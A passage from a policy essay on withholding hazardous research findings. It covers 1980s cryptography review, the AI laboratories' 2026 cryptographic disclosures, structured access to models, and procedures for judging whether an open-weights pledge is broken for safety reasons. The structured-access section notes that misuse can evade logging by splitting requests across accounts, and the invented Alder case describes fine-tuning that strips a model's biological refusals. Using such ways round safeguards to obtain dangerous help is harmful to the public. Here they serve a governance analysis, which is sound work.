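- The committee would only give advice. Authors did not have to submit anything, and neither they nor their publishers had to do as the NSA asked.

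George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, was the only dissenter. In 1978 the government had imposed a secrecy order on a patent application for an encryption device he had helped invent, then withdrawn it after protests. Davida argued that review would discourage good research and that banks and other businesses needed strong encryption as much as the government did. He also did not think anyone could mark off the part of cryptography to control, because it drew on so much of mathematics and computer science. He thought the NSA should rely on staying ahead of other researchers, and a year later the Corson panel gave the same answer for American science in general.

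The scheme gave the NSA little control and did not stifle the field as Davida had feared. Some authors submitted papers, and the agency seldom objected. Others ignored the scheme, which faded as open research grew.

A 1989 case shows that a promise of confidentiality could fail to keep a paper private. Xerox had submitted a paper by its cryptographer Ralph Merkle for government review, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. Xerox agreed, but one of the paper's reviewers had passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

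An older secret lasted longer because very few people knew it. In 1974 IBM's researchers knew of a powerful attack on ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and designed a cipher for the US government to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the method secret. Two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, independently discovered it and published it around 1990, and IBM confirmed in 1994 that it had already known about it. Users of the government's cipher had been safer all along, but people who designed other ciphers in those years did not know to defend against the attack, and nobody had arranged to tell them.

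### Anthropic's lattice results

In late 2026 AI laboratories disclosed two sets of cryptographic findings within a week, and many people confused them.

| | Lattice results | Unpublished weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| Concern | Newer systems meant to resist quantum computers | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet today |
| Shared first with | Outside cryptographers and the US government | The US government |
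| Made public | The mathematics, on 30 November | Only their existence, in statements of 2 and 5 December |
| Independent public assessment | Yes, on the day of publication | None by 7 December |

Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some problems about them seem hard even for a quantum computer, so designers have built new encryption on those problems. Anthropic's AI found a quantum attack on some versions and results that support the security of others. On 16 November the company showed the work to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a newly formed panel of outside experts, and published the papers two weeks later.

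The panel's verdict came out the same day. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack would take vastly more computation against the current US standards than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. The panel advised organizations to keep moving to the new standards. It expected someone to improve the attack soon, and recommended the highest security level each application could support.

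Early access gave the experts time to work out how worried readers should be, and readers had more reason to believe them than a company describing its own discovery. Two weeks of early access is a small departure from openness, and the episode is a good model for checking a result before release. But nobody could have used the attack, and there was nothing to repair before publication, so Anthropic gave up little by publishing. That makes the episode a weak test of keeping a dangerous result secret.

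CIRG also urged AI laboratories to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack, and how much effort they had spent on each. People choosing an encryption system need these negative results because a serious attack that fails is evidence that the system is secure. A laboratory that keeps all its code-breaking research secret withholds this evidence as well as the dangerous results.

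### The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld

The other findings came from tests of unreleased models. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, did not affect the new post-quantum standards, and were unrelated to the lattice papers.

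The companies restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods or exact discovery timelines. Withholding the methods protects systems still in use. The case for withholding the dates is less obvious, though exact dates might help a rival estimate how quickly a given model could make the same discovery. But publishing the dates would let outsiders check how promptly the companies reported the weaknesses, which they now have to take on trust.

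A bank can replace its old encryption without knowing how anyone would attack it, so the government can tell everybody the remedy while keeping the method secret. Selective sharing lacked this advantage in the H5N1 case, because health services needed to know the mutations to watch for them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

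The public warnings were nonetheless confusing. On 2 December the NSA (2026) advised operators of national security systems to speed up the change immediately. It described the companies' discoveries, alongside the existing concern about quantum computers, as "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office wrote that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*.

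Both statements can be true. A weakness may be serious for secrets that must be kept for twenty years but harmless to someone paying a bill today. Few readers could work that out, however, because the NSA did not name the companies or algorithms at risk (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). In its guidance, the agency told operators to remove several widely used methods but did not say that anyone had weakened them. Edoardo Persichetti, a researcher in mathematical cryptography, told Paoletto (2026) that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

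*NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Bitcoin lost more than 20 percent of its value, a fall that began before any clarification came. By Saturday a US official was assuring Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, that nobody was draining bank accounts and that people did not need to hoard food. The two companies released their joint statement that day, as did the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, with his own. The agencies had created what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because every capable adversary now knew there was something to find. They could hardly have avoided this, since operators would not have hurried without a warning. A single statement explaining both the urgency and its limits would have done less damage.

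### The NSA's private requests

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December that the government and the laboratories had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation about their models' progress. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei could not tell whether all three had paused their research when the administration asked.

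The next day, a Reuters report in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two anonymous sources who said that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. Anthropic had been waiting since October, and Google's research had nearly stopped in November. The NSA was also considering rules that would require people in the industry to hold security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, give the agency a first look at any significant code-breaking result, and make it harder for commercial users to search for weaknesses with AI. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

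The 2026 requests compare poorly with the 1981 arrangement. In 1981 the study group published its terms, promised authors an explanation, gave them a way to appeal and left them free to refuse. The terms of the 2026 requests are not public. VandeHei compared the NSA's wider scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, without making clear why it kept this quiet. He still regarded the encryption effort as smart and proactive. A private warning system can be sensible when publicity would alert an attacker, but that risk justifies hiding the findings much more than it justifies hiding the rules for handling them.

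### Cryptographers on withholding

Few people in the field defend publishing everything immediately. Even Goldwasser, who opposes slowing research, accepts some delay in disclosure. CIRG welcomed research of this kind by AI laboratories, provided they disclosed the results responsibly. People in the field disagree about how long a delay should last, who should know in the meantime, and whether research should continue.

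In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's argument against slowing research. If the Reuters report is right, both companies had already paused such research by then. They may have been politely lobbying the NSA in public. Reuters reported that the pause frustrated some cryptographers and AI researchers because it stopped the leading American companies from studying old algorithms just when many people were worried about them.

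In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Soghoian (2026) objected to the choice of who was told. The government would not identify the affected encryption, and the experts who could have explained the danger stayed quiet. He wanted the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk. He also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, to speak for the government instead of the NSA.

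He distrusts the NSA because it both spies on foreign communications and defends systems against attack. "You never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots", he told Reuters, as Wheatley quoted him. The agency can use a weakness for spying until others repair it. In December it publicly urged operators to abandon vulnerable systems, which counts somewhat against his suspicion. The worry is more serious for the proposed rule on future discoveries, because the agency would see each one before anyone could judge whether it had acted as a defender.

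OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sided with the government. He said on a podcast broadcast on 6 December that encryption was a special case and that officials were right to decide "who sees what when". Geo News also quoted Soghoian's reply to plans of this kind, "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Altman is right that a company should not decide alone when to expose everyone's communications, but it doesn't follow that a single intelligence agency should.

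### What an interface adds for AI models

A paper gives its reader the whole method, permanently. An AI developer can keep the model on its own computers and let people send it requests through an interface. Toby Shevlane has called this structured access. The users get the benefit of the model's abilities without receiving its weights, and the developer can do three things that no journal can do after publication:

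| Control | Use with a model that designs proteins |
|---|---|
| Log | See that a customer who joined to design enzymes has begun asking about toxins |
| Limit | Refuse toxin requests from the public but answer them for an approved vaccine laboratory |
| Withdraw | Close the customer's account, or disable the function for everyone while experts investigate |

These controls change what a developer has to know before release. Before releasing GPT-2, OpenAI had to estimate how people would misuse it after downloading it. With GPT-3, OpenAI could observe requests through its platform and adjust the rules. A developer that provides access through an interface can begin with a few vetted users, as Anthropic did when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, and admit more if they cause no trouble. It can also reverse a mistaken decision for future requests.

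Closing a user's account doesn't take back the answers already given, and a user who has received a working recipe has something very like a paper. Logging helps only if someone recognizes misuse, and a careful attacker can divide a project into innocent-looking requests or spread it across several accounts. If someone steals the model's weights, none of these controls work.

Offering a model only through an interface also creates problems for honest users. A security company may not want an AI developer to read its research, and an academic who depends on a developer's permission may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result. Scientists can't inspect the model's internals or retrain it freely, and they may be unable to repeat an experiment after the developer retires the model. A pledge of "access" through an interface is therefore much narrower than a pledge of open weights, even if anyone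 can sign up.

The cryptography episode also showed that withholding a paper does little good if customers can get the same result from a model. A model that discovered a weakness once may be able to discover it again. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore announced stronger safeguards on both their commercial and internal models, to stop them from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. To share a result with only some people, institutions must now also control who can get it from any model able to reproduce it, which is possible only while no such model has open weights.

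### The conditions for selective sharing

| Case | Could recipients reduce the danger? | Vetting | Event to end the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 papers, 2012 | Partly, through surveillance and vaccines | No system available | None agreed |
| Botulinum sequence, 2013 | Yes, by testing antitoxins | Existing laboratory registration | An effective treatment |
| IBM's method of attack, 1974 | Yes, for one cipher | A small circle at IBM and the NSA | None planned; others rediscovered it |
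| Lattice results, 2026 | Yes, by assessing the attack | A few experts; criteria not public | Publication after two weeks |
| Unpublished weaknesses, 2026 | Yes, by replacing old encryption | Not public | None announced |

Sharing a hazardous result selectively makes sense only if the recipients can repair the weakness, develop a treatment or check the claim. Anyone else adds to the risk of a leak without contributing anything. Even a capable recipient may gain from leaving the danger in place. The NSA, for example, has the expertise to assess a weakness that a developer reports, but it could also use that weakness for espionage. If the developer also tells a purely defensive body, such as NIST, the weakness is less likely to be left open for that purpose.

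Institutions have to set up vetting before a hazardous result appears, and the vetting has to admit the right people. The government already has a system for granting security clearances, but these usually depend on citizenship, which is a poor guide to who can repair an encryption standard. According to one of the sources in Geo News, the government could classify work by some non-American cryptographers, who could then no longer read it. Indonesia and Vietnam would have had a similar complaint if the United States had classified the flu papers. Sharing a result with fewer people reduces the risk of a leak, but sharing it within only one country can exclude the people whom the danger affects.

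Finally, the parties need to name an event that will end the secrecy. The botulinum researchers were waiting for a treatment, so anyone could check whether one had arrived. The obvious event for the 2026 weaknesses is the replacement of vulnerable encryption, but that will happen at different times in different places. The two companies are aiming for the first half of 2027. A presidential order of June 2026 sets deadlines in 2030 and 2031 for the government's most important systems and gives agencies until 2035 to finish, according to Matishak and Martin. The companies may never publish if they wait until every old system has been replaced.

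Replacing the encryption won't protect messages that someone has already copied, and the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. The method for breaking the old encryption therefore stays dangerous for as long as the contents of those messages matter.

The secrecy may not last, because other laboratories could find the same weaknesses themselves. One of Reuters' sources said some estimates put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones. Even if the true gap is several times longer, rivals could catch up well before most organizations have replaced their encryption. A delay would still help if operators used it to protect their most sensitive systems, but a plan that depends on secrecy until 2035 is unlikely to succeed.

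## Which procedure would separate a safety reason from a competitive one?

Suppose a cautious company would withhold a model that helps people make weapons, and a self-interested company would withhold the same model because it can earn more by selling access. Outsiders then learn nothing about a company's motive from its decision to withhold the model. The announcement adds little, because a self-interested company can easily claim to be worried about safety. Outsiders need to look for things that a cautious company does more often than a self-interested one.

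### What a prior commitment is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest to apply with odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × (how often safety-led changes show the evidence ÷ how often advantage-led changes show it)

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose outsiders think a change to an openness pledge is equally likely to be safety-led or advantage-led. They then learn that the company had published a trigger in advance, meaning a specific test result that would make it withhold a model, and that the model met it. If 60 percent of safety-led changes and 20 percent of advantage-led ones follow such a trigger, the odds of a safety motive rise from even to 3 to 1, or a probability of 75 percent.

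| Evidence | Safety-led changes that show it, of 100 | Advantage-led changes that show it, of 100 | Probability of a safety motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company withheld the model | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| It followed a trigger published beforehand | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| It had published no trigger | 40 | 80 | 33% |
| It followed a trigger, after self-interested companies learned to publish them | 60 | 50 | 55% |

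The last row shows that companies can game any such test. Once outsiders start to trust companies that publish triggers, self-interested companies will publish them too, and a vague trigger commits them to nothing. A trigger is better evidence of a safety reason if it specifies a measurement and a threshold, and commits the company to release any model that scores below that threshold. A company looking for excuses to close its models would be reluctant to promise that, because most of them might score below it.

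Acts that put a company at a competitive disadvantage can also be evidence of a safety reason. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed that the company had delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and he called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that cared only about its lead would seldom accept such a delay.

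There are reasons to discount this evidence somewhat. The public has only Anthropic's word for the length of the delay, and better security for model weights protects both the public and the company's property. A reputation for safety also has commercial value. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that customers sometimes respond the same way. Amodei calls the resulting competition a "race to the top" and hopes it will push other companies to improve. If this works as intended, Anthropic earns back part of what its precautions cost, which makes them weaker evidence about its motives than their cost suggests.

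A cost best separates safety motives from competitive ones when it removes the gain that a self-interested company was after. If closing a model would bring in an extra $30 million, a company that has promised in advance to give that money away has no financial reason to invent a danger, but it still has a reason to close the model if it is worried about weapons.

Companies often have both motives, so estimating the probability of "a safety motive" simplifies a lot. It may be more useful to ask whether the company would have withheld the model even if that had cost it money. Independent review can also avoid part of the question, because if reviewers with nothing to gain examine the evidence and reach the same decision as the company, the decision is probably sound whatever the motive was.

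### Accountability for reasonableness

Health insurers face a similar problem. An insurer that refuses to pay for a treatment may be saving money for sicker patients or for its shareholders, and the patient can't tell which. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin addressed this in a 1997 article on "the legitimacy problem for insurers". *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework* traces the approach they called accountability for reasonableness to that article.

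Daniels turned to procedure because he thought no principle of justice was precise enough to settle such cases. *If You’re a Rawlsian, How Come You’re So Close to Utilitarianism* explains that people who agree that health care should protect everyone's opportunities can still disagree about how much priority to give the sickest patients over a larger total benefit for others. Hazardous research has the same difficulty, because no accepted principle determines how many months of delay to a vaccine would be justified by a one-in-a-thousand reduction in the risk of a pandemic.

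Daniels and Sabin set four conditions for a legitimate decision, which *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* applies to a hospital in Uganda:

- **Public reasons.** Anyone can find out what the institution decided and why.
- **Relevant reasons.** The decision rests on evidence and principles that fair-minded people would accept as relevant. Fair-minded people, in this sense, look for terms of cooperation they can justify to one another.
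- **Revision and appeal.** People can challenge the decision, and the institution can change it in response to what they raise.
- **Enforcement.** Some voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the institution meets the other three conditions.

An insurer that refuses to cover a drug gives a relevant reason if it says the drug works no better than a cheaper one, but not if it says its shareholders expect a higher dividend. For a developer that promised open weights, a relevant reason for withholding them would be a test showing that the model helps novices plan an attack. The prospect of losing customers to a rival might be a good reason never to have made the promise, but the people who relied on the promise have no reason to accept that prospect as a safety reason.

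Publicity is the hardest condition to carry over. The Ugandan hospital study states that "justice cannot abide secrets where people's well being is concerned." An insurer can publish its whole case without helping anyone hurt a patient, but a developer's whole case could often help someone cause harm. Disclosure therefore has to be split. The public can see the criteria, the general nature of the danger, the decision and the disagreements, while reviewers independent of the developer read the rest.

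The four conditions fit unevenly on three of the processes already described.

| Condition | NSABB, March 2012 | US policy of July 2026 | Withheld cryptography findings, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reasons | Mostly met: reasons of majority and minority published, but an influential briefing stayed secret | Partly met: yearly public report on recommendations | Weak: the public knows that weaknesses exist and what to install instead |
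| Relevant reasons | Mostly met: real weighing of risks and benefits, but too few options | Partly met: experts compare risks and benefits under vague definitions | Plausible, but outsiders cannot check |
| Revision and appeal | Partly met: the board revised its own advice, but nobody could appeal | Weak: policy review at least every four years, no appeal for a rejected project | None known |
| Enforcement | Weak: no outside body checked the process | Partly met: some audits of the process, much stronger penalties for scientists | None known |

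The NSABB explained its reasons best, largely because it published the six dissenters' views. Readers could see which facts divided the members and decide whom to believe.

The enforcement row needs careful reading because the heavy penalties in the US Government's July 2026 policy fall on scientists and institutions, whereas Daniels and Sabin were concerned with whether decision-makers follow fair procedures. The policy's provisions for decision-makers are milder. The review body must name its members, funding agencies must keep records that White House offices can audit, and officials may check a sample of studies to see whether different agencies apply the rules consistently. A scientist whose proposal the body wrongly judges too dangerous has no stated route of appeal, and the policy's definitions are so vague that it is hard to show a reviewer has misapplied them.

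The cryptography findings score lowest, although withholding the methods may well have been right. The public statements were only days old in early December, and the agencies may yet explain more. They could improve the score without revealing anything about an attack, by publishing the criteria for deciding whom to tell, naming an office that hears complaints from affected businesses, and setting a date for an outside review.

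A process can meet all four conditions and still reach the wrong answer, because five honest reviewers may underestimate a new kind of danger. But the conditions give people who lose the argument a reason to accept the decision for now and a way to reopen it when they have better evidence.

### Proposals for AI developers

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that several large technology companies founded in 2016, published recommendations for responsible publication in 2021. It wanted researchers to discuss the possible harms of their work in their papers, laboratory leaders to review those harms earlier in a project, and conferences to consider them in peer review. This would spread the habit of thinking about misuse with little extra effort. But the researcher, the laboratory and the conference would each make their own decision, and none of them has to follow the guidance.

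In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues propose a more formal process inside the company. A Catastrophic Risk Review Board, drawn from the company's safety and security teams, would use a standard questionnaire to examine findings and models before release. The company would store sensitive findings in private, time-stamped repositories, which would let researchers prove later that they made a discovery first. This weakens one selfish reason to publish but doesn't address selfish reasons to withhold, and the board's members would still work for the company that profits from the decision.

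*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes that developers and independent researchers report models' dangerous or defensively useful abilities to a clearing house in the US government. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary. The clearing house would pass the important ones to "defenders", chiefly agencies that can analyze a threat and prepare countermeasures. If a model turned out to be good at finding flaws in hospital software, for instance, the agencies responsible for hospitals could start repairs before the model's release. The developer would still decide whether to release it. The proposal covers only US companies and the US government, so a health ministry elsewhere could not count on a warning.

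Tiered release deals directly with open weights. *Beyond the Binary* recommends that government AI safety institutes develop risk thresholds and test methods with help from specialists in fields such as biology. A developer would then match the degree of openness to the evidence of safety. Most models could stay fully open. If a model exceeded a threshold but was still valuable to science, the developer could let vetted researchers download the weights, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank vet the people who use their records. Others could experiment in a sandbox, where they could work with the model but not copy its weights.

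The evidence would take the form of a safety case, in which the developer makes precise claims about a model, supports each with test results, and sets out the argument connecting them. An outsider can dispute a particular step in a safety case, which is much harder to do with a general assurance. However, the scheme puts the burden of proof on the developer that wants to release a model, so one that prefers to stay closed can avoid scrutiny by not making a case.

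Amodei's November essay goes furthest in limiting the developer's control. It outlines legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of development. The technology writer Michael Parekh (2026) summarizes the details in *AI*. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test leading models for dangers that include biological weapons and cyberattacks. The government could block a release or even an internal training run. Amodei wants these decisions to follow a defined administrative process so that they are not arbitrary or secretive. Evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees and would work rather like the examiners that regulators station inside banks.

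Anthropic (2026) had worked out some of the safeguards in June in a separate proposal, its *Advanced AI Framework*. Under one option, an agency could act only on listed violations, such as an evaluator who lacked independence or an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency might have to sue for a remedy, and the developer could seek a fast court review.

| Proposal | Who decides on a release | On what evidence | With what appeal |
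|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI guidance, 2021 | Researchers, laboratories and conferences, each separately | Authors' and reviewers' judgment of possible harms | No formal route |
| In-house review board | The company | A risk questionnaire and staff judgment | No outside route apparent |
| Clearing house for dual-use capabilities | The developer; government agencies prepare defenses | Reports from developers and independent researchers | None apparent, since the clearing house does not rule on releases |
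| Tiered release of open weights | The developer, using thresholds from safety institutes | Tests of specific threats, set out in a safety case | None apparent |
| Amodei's outline, November 2026 | The developer, unless the government blocks it | Tests by agencies or licensed outsiders; evaluators inside the company | A defined administrative process; Anthropic's June framework suggests court review |

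Anthropic has its own interest in these rules. It keeps its weights private and competes with companies that give theirs away, so a law that made open release harder could help it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes rules for its own benefit. However, the power to block an internal training run would also apply to Anthropic, and it would hurt a leading developer more than most. OpenAI's leaders published an essay on the same day calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, but according to Parekh they did not mention a government role or enforcement.

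All these proposals aim mainly to prevent dangerous releases, and none would directly make a developer defend a decision to stay closed. Anthropic's June framework comes closest, since it would have an independent evaluator read the company's full risk report and publish an opinion on whether the redactions in the public version were appropriate. Someone could review a decision to withhold a model in the same way, asking whether the danger justified withholding as much as the company did.

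### A worked case

Alder is an invented company that has promised to publish the weights of every language model it trains. A year before the events described here, it added a condition to the pledge.

Before each release, an outside laboratory tries to strip the new model's safeguards, because people who download the weights can do that too. It then gives volunteers without biological training a set of written planning tasks related to biological weapons. One group uses the new model and another uses the best models already available for download. If the new model raises the success rate by 15 percentage points or more, Alder will hold the weights back. Otherwise, Alder must publish them within 30 days.

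The tasks would be useful to an attacker, so Alder keeps them private. Instead, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the task file, a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing even one word would produce a different code. Reviewers who later read the tasks can recompute the code and confirm that Alder did not rewrite the test after seeing the result.

In March, 12 of the 40 volunteers with the new model succeed, compared with 4 of 40 in the other group. This difference of 20 percentage points meets the trigger. Because the groups are so small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 37 points. The result is enough to justify a pause but too uncertain to justify breaking the pledge permanently.

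The next day Alder announces that it is withholding one set of weights for 60 days because of a biological risk. It names neither the pathogen nor the kind of help the model gave. It continues to publish a smaller model that passed the test and papers unrelated to the risk, so the exception covers only what the risk justifies. It also sends the full results to a government clearing house, which can alert laboratories that work on defenses.

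A standing outside body draws five reviewers by lot from a pool of 40 people it has already vetted. None of the five owns shares in Alder or a rival, has worked for either in the past two years, or hopes to use the model. All large developers contribute to the fund that pays the reviewers' fees. The pool includes public-health specialists from several countries and people who build on open models, because both groups would suffer some of the harm from a bad decision.

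The reviewers choose their own witnesses, which avoids the complaint that Osterholm made about the NSABB's meeting. They repeat the test with 100 volunteers in each group, and 26 succeed with the new model and 9 without it. The difference is 17 points, with a plausible range of about 7 to 27. The danger looks a little smaller than in March but much more certain.

The reviewers rank every option in writing, once before their discussion and once after it, and later publish the totals. Alder may not ask them for a simple yes or no.

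| Option | What others would receive | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | All the weights | Nobody can recall them |
| Remove the dangerous ability, test again, then release | Nearly all of the model's usefulness | Further training might restore the ability |
| Release the weights to vetted researchers | Full research use for a few | One recipient could leak them |
| Provide a sandbox | Experiments without a copy of the weights | Researchers depend on Alder's permission |
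| Sell access through an interface with biological filters | Answers, but no weights | Alder profits from breaking its pledge |
| Withhold everything | Nothing | The public loses every benefit |

Four reviewers prefer to remove the ability and test again, and to give vetted defensive laboratories access in the meantime. The fifth would release the weights now. She expects another company to publish an equally capable model within six months, and thinks that until then the delay will hurt honest researchers more than it will hinder attackers.

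On day 55 the reviewers publish the size of the effect, the options they rejected and why, and the dissent in the dissenter's own words. They also list the kinds of evidence they left out and who has read that evidence. An expert who took no part in the decision checks each omission and publishes an opinion on whether it was necessary.

Alder can appeal, and so can a university that was refused access or a biosecurity group that finds the vetting too loose. Three other members of the pool hear the appeal and must answer within 30 days. They can send the decision back with instructions, and Alder has agreed in advance to obey them. The 1981 cryptography scheme also gave authors a second committee, but without an advance agreement to obey it.

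After six months, Alder can no longer call the closure temporary unless a new panel renews the hold. Without a renewal, Alder must either release the weights or announce that it has amended its pledge and face any criticism that follows. The weights are not published automatically at the deadline, because the reviewers might simply be late and doing so would be reckless. A renewal needs new evidence, since conditions outside Alder may have changed.

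Alder calls its weights too dangerous to release but sells access to the same model to anyone with a credit card, which invites suspicion. The two positions can be consistent, because an interface lets Alder filter biological requests and close accounts. But Alder also earns money this way that it would not have earned by keeping its promise.

The original pledge dealt with this too. During a hold, Alder may sell filtered access, but it must pay the extra profit into the fund for reviewers and biological defense. It may not sell the unfiltered model or sign exclusive contracts for it. An outside accountant estimates the extra profit at $30 million over the six months. The estimate is rough because nobody knows exactly what Alder would have earned after an open release, and Alder still gains experience and customer relationships that the estimate doesn't include.

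The payment gives outsiders better evidence of Alder's motive. If 50 percent of safety-led companies would accept such a rule but only 10 percent of advantage-led ones would, accepting it multiplies the odds of a safety motive by five. The trigger had already raised those odds to 3 to 1, so they become 15 to 1, a probability of about 94 percent. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are illustrative. The multiplication assumes that the two signs are independent once the motive is known, but a company that wants to look responsible may adopt both, so the true figure would be lower.

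Alder's engineers first train the model to refuse biological questions, but the outside laboratory restores its ability to answer them with a little further training. The engineers then retrain the model without the most dangerous material. In the next test, 13 of 100 volunteers succeed with it, compared with 10 of 100 using the open models then available. The difference of 3 points is well below the trigger, and the panel confirms that the laboratory could not restore the ability. Alder publishes the retrained weights in the seventh month, after one short renewal.

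The original weights stay with the vetted laboratories. Alder announces this as a permanent exception to its pledge, because it no longer expects to release them and continuing to call the restriction a hold would be misleading.

### Objections

#### Reviewers can be captured

Few people understand both biological weapons and AI models, and many of those who do have worked for a developer, hope to, or depend on one for access. Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the most lenient reviewer. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. It also suggests pooled funding and a waiting period before an evaluator may take a job with a developer.

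Random selection helps as long as most of the pool is impartial. If 20 percent of the pool would support the developer whatever the evidence, the chance that they form a majority on a random panel of five is about 6 percent. If 40 percent would, the chance rises to 32 percent. A developer that could choose its own panel would need only three sympathetic people in the whole pool. Companies therefore have reason to try to influence the body that vets the pool, as do governments, which can replace its members. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for credible oversight of the auditors themselves. More oversight does not remove the problem, but a company would have to influence several bodies at once, and published dissents would give outsiders a chance to notice.

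#### The evidence may be too dangerous to publish

In Alder's case the public sees the size of the effect, the comparison with existing models and the reviewers' disagreement, none of which would help anyone make a weapon. It never sees the tasks or the model's answers. Anthropic's June framework sets a useful standard for public risk reports. A reader should be able to reach about the same overall conclusion on the level of risk as someone who has seen everything. If a summary can't meet that standard, the reviewers can at least say so.

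Even a careful announcement may tell thieves which model is worth stealing. Alder can reduce this risk by securing the weights before it announces the hold, and if that takes a few days, the reviewers can confirm the reason afterwards. Complete silence is hard to defend for a company that has made a public promise, because people will notice that the expected model has not appeared and guess why.

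Reviewers may also need to see how a company behaves over time, because the company can tidy up its documents before a panel arrives. Evaluators with an employee's access would be harder to mislead, but they would also learn trade secrets, and working alongside the people they judge would bring back the danger of capture.

#### Review is slow

A long review can erase most of a developer's lead and keeps honest users waiting. A deadline protects against this, but its effect depends on what happens when the reviewers miss it. In comments on OpenAI's proposal for governing advanced AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that developers could release a model if the federal evaluator did not finish in time, and that the evaluator could not block a release in any case. The agency's staffing would therefore limit how strong the rule could be. The institute suggests that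 a government-run assessment might be faster than building a private industry of assessors from scratch, since there are only about five leading laboratories.

When a review runs late, the default should depend on whether anyone can undo the release. The developer can reasonably go ahead with hosted access, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if necessary, but it should wait to release open weights because nobody can withdraw them. A company could exploit that default by withholding information from the reviewers, so time should not count toward the hold while the company leaves a question unanswered, and the extra profit should keep going into the fund.

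The test is also less of a burden if it is in place before the model is finished. According to Lotz, Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model that advances the frontier to help improve the next one. Alder's reviewers could not repeat an experiment with 200 people in two weeks, but they might have time for a first look that clears most models.

#### Rivals are not bound

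Alder's restraint achieves little if another developer publishes an equally dangerous model the following week. *Beyond the Binary* describes a similar case. In 2025, Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as potentially carrying a high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek's openly available R1, updated that May, scored higher on overall measures of ability. Those measures did not test weapons knowledge, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous, but nobody had a common standard for comparing the two.

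Alder's trigger partly answers this objection because it compares the new model with those already available. If a rival's release makes Alder's weights no more useful to an attacker than what anyone can download, Alder no longer has a reason for the hold and can end it. The reviewers should make that comparison themselves, so that Alder can't use a reckless rival as an excuse.

The hold may still be worthwhile if it lasts only a few months. The clearing house can use the time to warn laboratories and hospitals, which will need the warning even more if a rival is about to publish. Legislation of the kind Amodei proposes could bind every large developer in one country. But Anthropic's June framework would cover only companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. A small company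 with a specialized biological model could fall outside it, even though the model's weights might be more dangerous to publish.

Developers abroad would remain free to publish. Amodei wants the United States to try to coordinate with China on AI safety, and notes that the White House has taken steps toward a hotline between the two countries for reporting incidents. The two governments could use it to warn each other about a dangerous ability, but it would not oblige anyone to withhold a model. Until governments agree to more than a hotline, a company like Alder can show that its reasons are honest and give defenders some time, but it cannot promise that the danger will stay contained.
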